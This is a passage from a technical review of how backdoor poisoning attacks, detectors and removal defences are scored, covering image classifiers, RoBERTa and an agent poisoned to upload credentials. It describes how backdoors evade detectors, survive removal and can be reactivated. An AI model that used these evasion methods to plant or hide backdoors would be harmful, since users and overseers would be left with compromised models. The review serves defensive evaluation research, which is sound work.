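Measuring suspicion comes closest to the realistic task, because the reader sees poisoned and clean texts together. The reader can then notice the repeated cinema sentence, which would score well on naturalness.

BITE also automatically limits its changes while poisoning the data. It rejects a new word if a language model gives the word a probability below 0.03 in that position, or if the change would lower the similarity to the original sentence below 0.9. It changes or adds at most 35 words for every 100 in the text. In one example, "I don't like this movie" becomes "I just really don't like this film", which reads naturally although three of its seven words are new or different. As with DSBA, good similarity scores are partly a result of these limits,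 so human ratings are more independent evidence.

### When anyone looks

Whether a visible trigger matters depends on who sees the poisoned data. Gupta and colleagues assume that developers read some of their training data to check its quality and some test data to check that it is valid. This is reasonable for a few thousand film reviews, but much less so for a pretraining corpus of hundreds of millions of documents, where a reader is very unlikely to come across any of 250 poisoned ones, even if the trigger is obvious. In Nguyen and Tran's scenario, the attacker trains the model and delivers it to the customer. The customer never receives the poisoned training images, so only the images that the attacker later submits could reveal the trigger.

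When someone reads the training data, the trigger may be the least noticeable part of a poisoned example. If a photo of a dog is invisibly warped and labeled "bird", a person can still see that the label is wrong. The date that triggers Pallakonda and colleagues' agent looks ordinary, but half of the training conversations contain the command that uploads credentials, so a developer who opened ten at random would almost certainly find it. Image scores such as SSIM and naturalness ratings of the trigger don't measure how noticeable the wrong label or the command is.

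For inputs to a finished model, a trigger's visibility matters when a person checks them. Li and colleagues imagine administrators who inspect images and grow suspicious of a strange pattern. Many systems process images without anyone looking at them, and there a bright square is no disadvantage to the attacker. Where a guard is present, a trigger can be visible as long as it looks ordinary. Guards don't stop visitors for wearing glasses, even though a pair changes thousands of pixels and would score badly on every measure that compares an image with the original.

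A faint trigger can also be lost before the image reaches the model, for example when a camera photographs it. In a small test of WaNet, Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The attack still succeeded on 96% of the warped images.

Visibility may matter most after an attack has worked. If a car fails to stop at a stop sign, investigators will look closely at that sign and at the images the car recorded. They can test a sticker on other signs, but they may miss a slight warp and mistake the failure for an ordinary error.

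## Scoring an attack against automated detectors

A trigger that people overlook can still leave traces that a program can detect. Detectors perform three tasks, each with its own unit of scoring.

| Task | Unit of scoring | When the detector runs |
|---|---|---|
| Is this model backdoored? | One model | Once, before the model goes into use |
| Is this training sample poisoned? | One training sample | Before or during training |
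| Does this input carry a trigger? | One input | At every query |

An attack can evade detection in one of these tasks but not in another, so a claim that it evades detection has to name the task. Xian, Wang and colleagues treat the third task as a separate problem in *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses*.

Reliably scoring a detector takes more computation when it judges whole models rather than single inputs. A tester can quickly run an input detector on 9,000 images, but testing a model detector on 9,000 models would take 9,000 training runs. Most scores for model detectors are therefore based on a few dozen models.

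### Error rates and thresholds

Most detectors give each item a suspicion score and flag the item if its score exceeds a threshold. Two rates describe the result:

True positive rate = flagged backdoored items ÷ all backdoored items

False positive rate = flagged clean items ÷ all clean items

Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged, so an attack can evade a detector at one threshold and be caught at another.

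Neural Cleanse, an influential model detector from 2019, shows how this happens. For each label, it searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to images of other classes. A backdoor is a shortcut to the target label, so the change for that label should be unusually small. The detector adds up the pixel changes to get a size for each label and calculates

anomaly index = |smallest size − median size| ÷ (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

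Neural Cleanse estimates the size of the smallest trigger that makes the model predict each label, and flags the model if one label's trigger is unusually small. Its anomaly index is the trigger's distance from the median size, divided by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances, and the usual threshold is 2. Suppose that the sizes for nine CIFAR-10 labels are 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110, and the size for "bird" is 20. The median size is 82.5 and the median distance from it is 12.5, which becomes 18.5 after scaling. The index for "bird" is therefore 62.5 ÷ 18.5, or 3.4, and Neural Cleanse flags the model. If the size for "bird" were 50, the index would be 1.75, so the attack would evade Neural Cleanse at a threshold of 2 but not at 1.5.

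The area under the curve (AUC) summarises all thresholds at once. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Two detectors with the same AUC can still differ greatly in practice:

- Detector A scores 60% of the backdoored models above every clean model and cannot tell the other 40% from clean ones.
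- Detector B scores 60% of the clean models below every backdoored model and cannot tell the other 40% from backdoored ones.

Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 0.80. At a false positive rate of 1%, detector A catches about 60% of the backdoored models and detector B only 2.5%. Reporting the true positive rate at a fixed low false positive rate shows this difference.

### When backdoors are rare

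Suppose a detector has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%, and someone runs it on 100,000 models, 100 of which are backdoored. It flags 95 of the backdoored models and 4,995 of the 99,900 clean ones, so only about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are correct. On a test set where half the models are backdoored, 95% of its alarms would be correct.

A pass is more informative. Only 5 of the 94,910 models that pass are backdoored, or about one in 19,000, compared with one in 1,000 before the check. The detector is useful for a first screening if someone can examine the 5,090 flagged models more closely.

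Poisoned training samples are usually rare too. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a detection method called CT on CIFAR-10. CT trains an extra network on the suspect data mixed with clean images that have random labels. The random labels destroy the network's ability to recognize ordinary objects but leave the link between trigger and target intact, so CT flags the images for which the network still predicts the dataset's label. The table shows some of the results, including those for Grond, the paper's own attack. The last column is calculated from the paper's counts.

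| Attack | Poisoned images | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2,500 | 100% | 3.3% | 61% |
| BadNets | 150 | 100% | 0.4% | 40% |
| Adap-Patch | 150 | 57% | 7.7% | 2.2% |
| Grond | 2,500 | nearly 100% | 1.4% | 79% |
| Grond | 1,250 | 9% | 14.8% | 1.6% |
| Grond | 150 | 19% | 12.7% | 0.5% |

With 150 poisoned images, CT finds every BadNets image at a very low false positive rate, but most of the images it flags are clean. Against Grond with 1,250 poisoned images, fewer than 2.5% of the images it flags are poisoned, which is worse than picking at random. With 2,500 poisoned images, CT catches almost all of them, so Grond evades CT only when the number of poisoned images is low enough.

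### Early tests of three model detectors

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) tested the model detectors Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD under varied ordinary conditions, such as different tasks and networks. Each detector failed in some cases, even though none of the attacks was designed to evade detection.

Neural Cleanse cannot work on a task with two classes. With only two trigger sizes, the median lies halfway between them, so each size's distance from the median equals the median distance. The anomaly index is therefore always 1 ÷ 1.4826, or 0.67, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Every attack on a two-class model evades the detector at its usual threshold, so evading it is not evidence that the attack is stealthy.

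Qiu and colleagues also ran Neural Cleanse on four large networks, each trained on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, with and without a simple patch backdoor. Neural Cleanse classified both versions correctly in only one of the eight cases. It flagged both versions in two cases and neither in five. Overall, it flagged 3 of 8 backdoored models and 2 of 8 clean ones, so its flags were almost no help in telling them apart.

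The threshold itself causes some of the false alarms. The 95% figure attached to an index above 2 comes from the normal curve, where about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the centre. Qiu and colleagues repeat the common misreading that a model above this threshold is more than 95% likely to be backdoored. If the sizes for a clean model's labels followed a normal curve independently, the smallest would be small enough to push the index above 2 about a fifth of the time with ten labels, and about 63% of the time with 43, the number of traffic-sign classes.

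ABS relies on the assumption that one or a few neurons carry the backdoor. It missed backdoors with an ASR of nearly 100% when 11% of the training data was poisoned. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the assumption rarely holds.

MNTD is a meta-classifier, a program trained on many clean and backdoored models to tell the two apart. It had a good AUC but could not usefully classify a single model. AUC measures how well a detector ranks many models against one another, but a user with one model needs a threshold that works for that model. Small changes to MNTD's settings also sharply lowered its AUC.

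### How the planting changes the detection rate

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, asked whether detectors that do well on a standard benchmark still work when the backdoor was planted with unusual training settings. They tested three:

- PICCOLO and DBS search for words that push clean texts towards a target label, much as Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to an image.
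- The Meta Classifier calculates five simple statistics for each layer's weights, such as the average and the maximum, and was trained on 100 models, half of them backdoored.

The detectors were first run on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition. Half of the classifiers were backdoored. The last column applies the measured rates to a population where one model in 1,000 is backdoored.

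| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Alarms that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 81% | 4% | 2% |
| DBS | 69% | 17% | 0.4% |
| Meta Classifier | 69% | 0% | Unknown |

The Meta Classifier flagged none of the 70 clean models, but the 95% Wilson interval for its false positive rate extends to 5.2%. If the true rate were that high, only about 1% of the models it flagged would be backdoored. Seventy clean models are too few to show that a detector is fit for screening large collections.

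Yan and colleagues then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a language model similar to BERT. The models were trained to classify film reviews or detect hate speech, and the trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or a grammatical structure. They varied three settings that determine how strongly the model learns from the poisoned data: the poisoning rate, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data.

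| Training | Poisoning rate | Learning rate | Length of training | Average ASR across the six settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3% | Typical | Until ASR reaches 70% | 75% to 98% |
| Aggressive | 3% | Higher | Much longer | 75% to 100% |
| Conservative | 0.5% | Lower | Until ASR reaches 70% | 74% to 91% |

Clean accuracy was between 91% and 95% throughout, so it gave no hint of how a backdoor had been planted.

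Two datasets, three triggers and three detectors gave 18 comparisons. Aggressive and conservative training each made the backdoor harder to detect than moderate training in 12 of them. Aggressive training mostly affected DBS and the Meta Classifier, and conservative training mostly affected PICCOLO.

A count of 12 out of 18 is modest evidence, since a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 18 tosses about 12% of the time. In some comparisons, detection could hardly fall further, because PICCOLO already missed nearly every moderately trained model on film reviews. The size of the changes is more convincing. On hate speech, for example, the Meta Classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

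Part of the effect of conservative training may come from weaker backdoors, since its ASR was usually lower. Weaker backdoors cannot explain the results for aggressive training, where ASR was 100% in five of the six settings.

Yan and colleagues trace the failures to different causes. After aggressive training, only the exact trigger activates the backdoor, so a search for the trigger gets no signal when it is close. The model's weights also move far from those of the models used to train the Meta Classifier. After conservative training, the search does get this signal, but the true trigger produces a weaker response and doesn't stand out.

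The evidence for this last point is a loss of about 5.0 at the true trigger, compared with 0.6 after moderate training. A loss of 5.0 is hard to reconcile with an ASR above 70%. On a two-class task, every success has a loss below 0.7, so the failures would have to average about 15, which corresponds to a probability of less than one in a million for the target label. The loss and the ASR were probably measured under different conditions.

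The main experiment also scores only backdoored models. Calculating a false positive rate or AUC for each result would require clean models trained in the same three ways. If aggressive training moves all of the Meta Classifier's scores below its threshold, a lower threshold might recover the lost detections, but no threshold will if the training mixes the scores of clean and backdoored models. Readers can't tell from the published detection rates which of these happened, though a user who kept the usual threshold would miss the backdoor either way.

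The experiments cover only classification tasks on one fairly small model, but they show that a single detection rate for a benchmark can hide large differences between triggers, datasets and training settings. Yan and colleagues suggest adding models trained at several intensities to the meta-classifier's training set.

### Traces in the input, the features and the parameters

Detectors can look for a backdoor in a model's inputs, features or parameters. A backdoor is stealthy in input space if triggered inputs look ordinary. It is stealthy in feature space if triggered inputs don't form a separate cluster from ordinary inputs of the target class, and in parameter space if no small set of weights or neurons stands out.

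Making an attack stealthier in one space can make it easier to detect in another. Xu and colleagues note that attacks with invisible triggers can stand out more in feature space than BadNets or Blended. They suspect that a faint change to the input needs a stronger response inside the network to change the label.

To measure traces in the parameters, they used a score called TAC, which shows how much the trigger changes a neuron's output:

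TAC = average over clean images x of ‖a(x) − a(T(x))‖

Here a(x) is the neuron's output for image x, and T adds the trigger. In a convolutional network, a "neuron" is a channel that produces a grid of values. Xu and colleagues compared 512 such neurons in clean and backdoored networks and found that some neurons in the backdoored ones had far higher values.

They then switched off the neurons with the highest TAC. For each of ten earlier attacks, they found a cut-off that removed the backdoor and left clean accuracy high. With Grond, whose training spreads the backdoor over many neurons, switching off the high-TAC neurons also lowered clean accuracy. Computing TAC requires the trigger, so a defender can't use it as a detector. It shows whether the backdoor is concentrated in a few neurons, but not whether someone without the trigger could find them.

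Xu and colleagues therefore also ran 12 existing attacks against defences that don't need the trigger. On CIFAR-10, each attack's ASR fell below 60% against at least one of nine methods for pruning or fine-tuning the network. Grond's ASR stayed above 76% against all nine.

Their test of model detectors is less conclusive. They trained 20 networks with Grond at each of three poisoning rates and counted how many each detector flagged.

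| Detector | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Tabor | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| FeatureRE | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Unicorn | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| BTI-DBF | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Xu and colleagues call these shares detection accuracy, but they are true positive rates because all of the networks were backdoored. Without results for clean networks, we can't tell whether flagging 5 of 20 reflects weak detection or the detector's usual false alarm rate. With only 20 networks, even zero detections are consistent with a true detection rate of up to 16%.

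Xu and colleagues report that Unicorn tends to flag every class as a backdoor target, even in clean models. That fits its scores of 0 of 20 only if a network with every class flagged counts as undetected. A detector that flags every class would then get the same score as one that flags none.

### A stealth score based on information

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, propose a score that reverses the usual visual ranking. It uses mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another:

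I(X;T) = Σ p(x,t) × log [p(x,t) ÷ (p(x) × p(t))]

In this formula, X is the input image and T is the network's representation of it in the last hidden layer. If the input is equally likely to be any of four images, the mutual information is 2 bits when T identifies the image and 1 bit when T only narrows it down to two.

Liu and colleagues tracked this value during training, separately for poisoned images, clean images of the target class and other classes. They also tracked how much information T contains about the network's predictions. Their stealth score uses the resulting curves to rate how smoothly the poisoned data blend into the model's learning.

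Among six attacks, BadNets consistently rated as highly stealthy, ahead of many attacks whose triggers people can hardly see. A person could spot its white square trigger at once, but the network learns it with little disturbance. This result is compatible with measures such as SSIM, which compare an image with its original without using the model.

Measurements of the model also conflict. Tajalli and colleagues found that patch attacks leave large traces in both features and parameters. Both results could hold, since the information score describes how information changes during training, while their result describes the finished network. But the information score doesn't show that BadNets would escape a feature-based detector.

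Two details of the method also limit the ranking. In an ordinary network, I(X;T) stays constant during training because even tiny differences in T can identify the image. Liu and colleagues therefore add random noise inside the network, and the measured values depend partly on how much they add. They also poisoned 10% of every class for dirty-label attacks such as BadNets, but only 10% of the target class for clean-label attacks. On CIFAR-10 that is roughly 5,000 images versus 500, so differences between the two kinds of attack could reflect the amount of poisoned data as well as the trigger.

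### What cryptographic undetectability claims

All of these scores concern particular detectors, and a better one might appear next year. Cryptography offers a claim about every efficient detector at once, meaning every program whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. The standard measure is the detector's advantage:

advantage = |true positive rate − false positive rate|

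The detector with rates of 95% and 5% has an advantage of 0.9, and guessing has an advantage of zero. A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if every efficient detector has an advantage close to zero, whatever threshold it uses.

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir introduced two versions of this guarantee in 2022. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026), the detector in the black-box version can only send inputs to the model and observe the outputs, while in the white-box version it also has every weight and the training data.

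The black-box guarantee is possible for any kind of model. The backdoor responds only to inputs that carry a valid digital signature, which nobody can forge without the attacker's secret key. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), this requires only that one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, which most of modern cryptography also assumes. But Eggen and colleagues point out that anyone who inspects the weights can easily find the part that checks the signature.

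The white-box guarantee is stronger but covers much simpler models. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer and random weights. In one of them, the clean and backdoored weights come from these distributions:

clean: N(0, I)  backdoored: N(0, I + θννᵀ)

The clean weights vary equally in all directions. The backdoored weights vary slightly more along one secret direction ν, which has only a few nonzero coordinates, and θ sets how much more. Finding such a direction is known as sparse principal component analysis. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that no efficient program can do it when the signal is weak enough. Even under that assumption, a detector's advantage over random guessing shrinks towards zero more slowly than cryptographers normally require.

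The proof requires clean weights to follow a known distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) identifies this as a main limit of the result, since the weights of real trained networks have no known distribution. That paper proposes a version for trained image classifiers, but Eggen and colleagues object that its "clean" reference is the trained network with random noise added to the weights, rather than the original trained network. Kalavasis and colleagues extend the result to general networks by scrambling them with a technique called obfuscation. Their extension remains impractical, and even models without a backdoor would have to contain scrambled circuits.

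Eggen and colleagues strengthen one direction in the last layer of ResNet18 and vision transformers after training. They argue that a detector would struggle to notice this because trained weights already vary more along some directions that encode useful features, so an unusually strong direction is poor evidence of a backdoor. The argument is reasonable, but they acknowledge that undetectability is an unproven conjecture. The secret direction is no longer random, since they derive it from the boundary between two classes, and they assume that the user can't train clean models for comparison.

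Their experiments are inconclusive. They tested Neural Cleanse on 16 combinations of network, dataset and class pair, with ten seeds each, and reported no detections. But they counted a combination as detected only if Neural Cleanse identified the correct target in at least half of the seeds, so it could have succeeded in four of the ten and still been scored as a failure. Their attack also works on only one source class, and Qiu and colleagues list Neural Cleanse among the detectors that are ineffective against such attacks in general.

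The definition of undetectability also covers simple tests, such as measuring clean accuracy. Anyone who knew what accuracy to expect could detect the backdoor from the nine-point drop in one of the tissue experiments, without searching the weights for a hidden direction.

Even a proven guarantee would cover only one of the three detection tasks. Eggen and colleagues limit their claim to the change in the weights and exclude the trigger, so a program that checks inputs might still catch the attack when someone uses it.

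## Scoring what is left after an attempt to remove the backdoor

Removal defences usually fine-tune the network on a small set of clean data, prune the neurons that seem to carry the backdoor, or do both. They aim for a low attack success rate (ASR), but a defence can also lower the ASR by ruining the model. For example, a network that labels every image "truck" has an ASR of 0% when the target label is "bird". Testers therefore also need to measure clean accuracy, the share of inputs without the trigger that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the same share for inputs with the trigger.

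### Where the triggered inputs end up

Robust accuracy has the same denominator as ASR:

Robust accuracy = (test inputs with y ≠ t and F(T(x)) = y) ÷ (test inputs with y ≠ t)

Each triggered input receives the target label, its correct label or some other wrong label, so ASR and robust accuracy cannot add up to more than 100%. (They can if the tester leaves in images of the target class.) Two repaired networks with the same ASR can treat triggered images very differently:

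| | Target label (ASR) | Correct label (robust accuracy) | Other wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 3% | 92% | 5% |
| Network B | 3% | 60% | 37% |

An attacker who needs the label "bird" fails against both networks, but one who needs only a wrong label still succeeds 40% of the time against network B.

Wu and colleagues use the third column to judge how well a defence restores the correct labels. Its value was smallest on CIFAR-10, then rose through German traffic signs (43 classes) and CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet. They conclude that recovery is harder with more classes. Ordinary errors probably explain much of this, because their clean ResNet18 mislabels about 29% of CIFAR-100 images and 42% of Tiny ImageNet images without any attack. But such errors don't explain the higher value on traffic signs, where the clean network is 98% accurate. It is fairer to compare recovery with the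 clean control model's accuracy on the same triggered inputs, which also accounts for triggers that hide part of the object.

### Two combined scores

BackdoorBench combines these measures into two scores, the defence effectiveness rate (DER), which Wu and colleagues took from an earlier paper, and the robust improvement rate (RIR), which they introduced:

DER = [max(0, drop in ASR) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] ÷ 2

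RIR = [max(0, rise in robust accuracy) − max(0, drop in clean accuracy) + 1] ÷ 2

Both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better for the defender. The table shows them for a backdoored CIFAR-10 network with an ASR of 100%, a clean accuracy of 90% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

| What the defence does | ASR after | Clean accuracy after | Robust accuracy after | DER | RIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 90% | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
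| Weakens the backdoor a little | 84% | 90% | 14% | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Makes the network call everything a truck | 0% | 10% | 11% | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Stops the trigger but often gives a wrong label | 3% | 89% | 41% | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Stops the trigger and restores the labels | 3% | 89% | 87% | 0.98 | 0.93 |

DER ranks the ruined network above both the untouched one and the one with a slightly weaker backdoor because it gives a point of ASR and a point of clean accuracy equal weight, and clean accuracy could fall by only 80 points. On a harder dataset, it can fall by even less. A Tiny ImageNet network that drops from 57.8% accuracy to random guessing, while its ASR drops from 100% to zero, has a DER of 0.71.

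RIR shows which network is ruined and separates the last two rows, but its scale also depends on the dataset. A defence that restored every label the clean network gets right would score about 0.97 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.79 on Tiny ImageNet. Neither RIR nor DER scores can be compared between datasets, and a DER of 0.6 could mean either a mild success or a severe failure.

DER is still used as a headline result. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) calls it the "Defense Efficacy Rate" and prints the formula as (max(0, ΔACC) − max(0, ΔASR + 1)) ÷ 2. Under that formula, perfect removal with no change in accuracy would score 0 or −1, depending on which way Δ is measured. This is presumably a misprint, but a reader who wants to recompute the scores needs the underlying ASR and clean accuracy.

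### When a defence seems to improve the model

The max(0, …) in both formulas turns any gain in clean accuracy into zero. This hides a problem that *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026) traced to a training setting. BackdoorBench trains its CIFAR-10 networks for 100 passes through the data. The learning rate falls gradually for most attacks, but for three of them (WaNet, Input-Aware and BPP) the first reduction is due only at pass 100, so it never takes effect. These networks stop at a lower accuracy, and a defence that fine-tunes them in effect finishes their training.

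To test this explanation, the researchers swapped the schedules of WaNet and BadNets and applied three fine-tuning and pruning defences to "twins", networks trained in the same way with almost no poison. BackdoorBench does not allow a poisoning rate of zero, so the twins had up to ten poisoned images and needed an ASR below 5%. The defences raised the twins' accuracy by about two points with the unfinished schedule and lowered it by 0.5 to 0.8 points with the normal one. In all 44 seeds, the direction of the change depended on the schedule, whichever attack the twin belonged to.

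Fine-tuning an undertrained model does help the user who receives it, as they acknowledge, but that benefit has nothing to do with removing a backdoor. Of the 48 defence papers they read in full, two based their claim that removal has no side effects mainly on such cases.

One proposal is to report how the same defence affects a twin model that was never poisoned. Of eight defences on BackdoorBench, seven lowered the twin's accuracy, by between 0.13 points for plain fine-tuning and 5.70 points for I-BAU. The eighth, ABL, which tries to unlearn suspicious training samples, ruined 41 of 50 twins. Most models that people screen are probably clean, so the loss on a clean twin is the one most users would see. The loss also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning lowered a twin's accuracy by 3.79 points with 1% of the clean data and by 0.28 points with all of it, so readers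 can't compare losses from two papers that give the defender different amounts of data.

### What 183 defence papers report

The survey by Abad and colleagues covers papers from nine AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025, plus two widely used defences that appeared elsewhere. Nearly 60% of the defences it covers work on a finished model and 33% work during training.

Fewer than half of the papers report clean accuracy, so nobody can calculate a DER for most of these defences. Some of these omissions are legitimate, because a detector that only flags models does not change their accuracy. Only about 5% of the papers give a running time.

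Abad and colleagues count about 58% of the papers as testing an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence (about 55% at AI conferences and 67% at security conferences). This contradicts their introduction, which says such tests almost never happen. However, the count doesn't measure how hard the attackers tried, and the five attacks that papers use most are old, with the newest dating from 2021.

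### The same defences on three datasets

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 or 16 defences (their paper gives both numbers), five attacks and four network designs. The datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They used each defence's default settings and included runs without poisoned data.

NAD, which fine-tunes a network to imitate a clean one's internal attention, and PDB, which acts during training, did consistently well on MNIST. Both kept clean accuracy between about 92% and 99% and reduced ASR to between 10% and 18%. CIFAR-100 was harder. The table gives averages over attacks and networks for six of the defences.

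| Defence | Clean accuracy, no attack | Clean accuracy, 5% poisoned | ASR, 5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadExpert | 82.4% | 82.2% | 87.9% |
| PDB | 71.6% | 62.2% | 22.0% |
| NAD | 68.3% | 61.8% | 20.5% |
| I-BAU | 39.6% | 38.6% | 25.9% |
| Metasift | 12.6% | 12.2% | 47.5% |
| AIBD | 3.6% | 2.8% | 17.4% |

BadExpert preserved the networks' accuracy but left their backdoors in place. AIBD ruined accuracy, even in networks that had no backdoor. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, AIBD's average attack success rate (ASR) was 0.0%, so a table of ASR alone would have ranked it first, even though its clean accuracy was only 3.5%. Averages also hide differences between attacks. For example, PDB and NAD cut the ASR of simple patch and overlay triggers to 1% or less.

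On ImageNet-1K, the largest dataset, only Metasift combined high accuracy (about 66% to 80%) with an ASR of at most 1%. The other defences left the backdoor working, reduced clean accuracy to almost nothing, or failed to finish, often because they exceeded a time limit of 10 or 24 hours. Metasift is a pre-training defence that cleans the data before training, so it did not remove a backdoor from a trained model.

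Oddly, Metasift did well on ImageNet-1K but ruined its networks on the much smaller CIFAR-100. Unsuitable default settings are a likely reason, and Abad and colleagues accept that using defaults probably made several defences look worse than they are. The experiments are good evidence that defences don't transfer to new datasets without adjustment, but weaker evidence of how well they could work with careful tuning.

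Abad and colleagues propose the mean absolute difference score (MADS) to measure how well a defence transfers. For each experiment, MADS is the average distance between the ASR on each dataset and the mean ASR across all of them. If a defence leaves an ASR of 5% on MNIST, 10% on CIFAR-100 and 90% on ImageNet-1K, the mean is 35% and the score is (30 + 25 + 55) ÷ 3, or about 37 points. A low score is meant to be good, but a defence that left an ASR of 90% on every dataset would get a perfect score of zero. I-BAU, PDB and a method called Trap and Replace all scored close to zero in the experiments. On ImageNet-1K, however, PDB had failed completely, and I-BAU and Trap and Replace had reduced clean accuracy to about zero, so MADS, like DER, can be good even when a defence has ruined the model.

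Here too, chance affects ASR more than it affects clean accuracy. When Abad and colleagues ran the defences ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100, clean accuracy barely changed for most of them, but ASR varied widely for more than half.

### Whether a low ASR means the backdoor is gone

Even a defence that passes all of these tests, with low ASR, high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, has been tested against only one trigger. (For language models, even the low ASR may be an artefact, as the replication that rescored removal on Llama showed.) A backdoor consists of a part of the network that recognises the trigger and a link from that part to the target label. Fine-tuning might break the recogniser but leave the link, and another pattern could then still reach it.

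In a 2026 study of "alternative triggers", Abad and colleagues looked for such patterns. They estimated how the original trigger shifts the network's features, and computed small image changes that shift the features in a similar way and produce the target label. The table shows ASRs on CIFAR-10 after NAD and after BAN, a defence that fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons.

| Original attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative after NAD |
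|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

After the defences are applied, most of the original triggers work on only about 10% of images, the same rate as on a clean model in this study, while the alternative triggers still work on most images. Abad and colleagues conclude that the defences remove the trigger but not the backdoor.

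The evidence doesn't quite establish that. The search computes a separate change for each image, whereas a trigger is usually one pattern that works on every image. An ordinary adversarial attack, which looks only for the target label and ignores the backdoor's features, did about as well on many of the undefended networks. Abad and colleagues report no result for the same search on a clean model, so a reader can't tell how much of the 63% to 87% comes from a leftover backdoor and how much from ordinary networks being easy to fool.

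They also retrained the networks on the alternative triggers with correct labels. On CIFAR-10, three of the four attacks still had an ASR above 95%. They take this as a sign that a large backdoor region survives. But adversarial examples would be expected to give the same result, because changes computed separately for each image give the network no common pattern to unlearn.

### Earlier work on reactivation

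Two studies from 2024 had already argued that removed backdoors can return, and both included clean models. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) searched for a small change to the original trigger that would make it work again. The table compares its success on defended and clean models when the search could use the model's weights.

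| Network and dataset | Clean model | Defended models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 8.92 points |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 53.33% | 67.14% | 13.81 points |
| VGG19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 16.35 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% | 71.04% | 31.28 points |

Most of the success on CIFAR-10 would have occurred without any backdoor. When the search could only query the model, the gap for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 shrank to about 3 points. But the gap is positive in every row, and on Tiny ImageNet it is too large to dismiss. *Low-ASR Backdoors* also found that backdoored models with a low ASR were easier to steer towards the target than clean ones.

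Zhu and colleagues also propose a score for what remains inside the network, the backdoor existence coefficient. It compares the activity of backdoor-related neurons on triggered images:

coefficient = average over layers of (s(D, B) − s(C, B)) ÷ (1 − s(C, B))

Here s is the similarity between two models' activity, and D, B and C are the defended, backdoored and clean models. The backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model 0. Many defended models had high coefficients despite an ASR near zero, and in most cases a higher coefficient went with easier reactivation. But a high coefficient doesn't by itself show that a model is dangerous. FST, a defence that resets the network's final layer, scored especially high, perhaps because the earlier layers still respond to the trigger as before, regardless of how the new final layer uses their output.

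Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, measured how quickly a repaired network relearns the backdoor. They trained repaired networks briefly on 1,000 samples, a few of them poisoned. This brought ASR back to about 85% on average in networks repaired with FST and 82% in those repaired with ANP, a pruning method. Clean models given the same training kept a low ASR, so adversarial weakness can't explain the recovery. The repaired networks had retained something that made the backdoor easy to relearn.

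The same study shows that thorough removal is possible. For comparison, Min and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored networks on images with the real trigger and correct labels, which a defender normally can't do. They also designed a defence, PAM, that uses reconstructed triggers and moves the weights further from those of the backdoored network.

| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, 5% poisoned | ASR after removal | ASR after brief retraining | Clean accuracy after retraining |
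|---|---|---|---|
| Real trigger, correct labels | 1.34% | 2.22% | 92.84% |
| PAM | 2.24% | 4.55% | 92.35% |

The backdoored networks started with an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.09% and a clean accuracy of 94.57%. PAM removed the backdoor less completely on Tiny ImageNet, where retraining raised the average ASR after PAM from 1.56% to 7.48%, and to 14.26% for one of the three attacks.

### What a defence author can reply, and how to settle it

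A defender can fairly object that the reactivation studies give the attacker powers that make the old backdoor unnecessary. An attacker who can compute a new pattern for every image could fool a clean network too, and one who can retrain the model could plant a new backdoor. On this view, the defence did what it was meant to do, because the one trigger the attacker planted no longer works.

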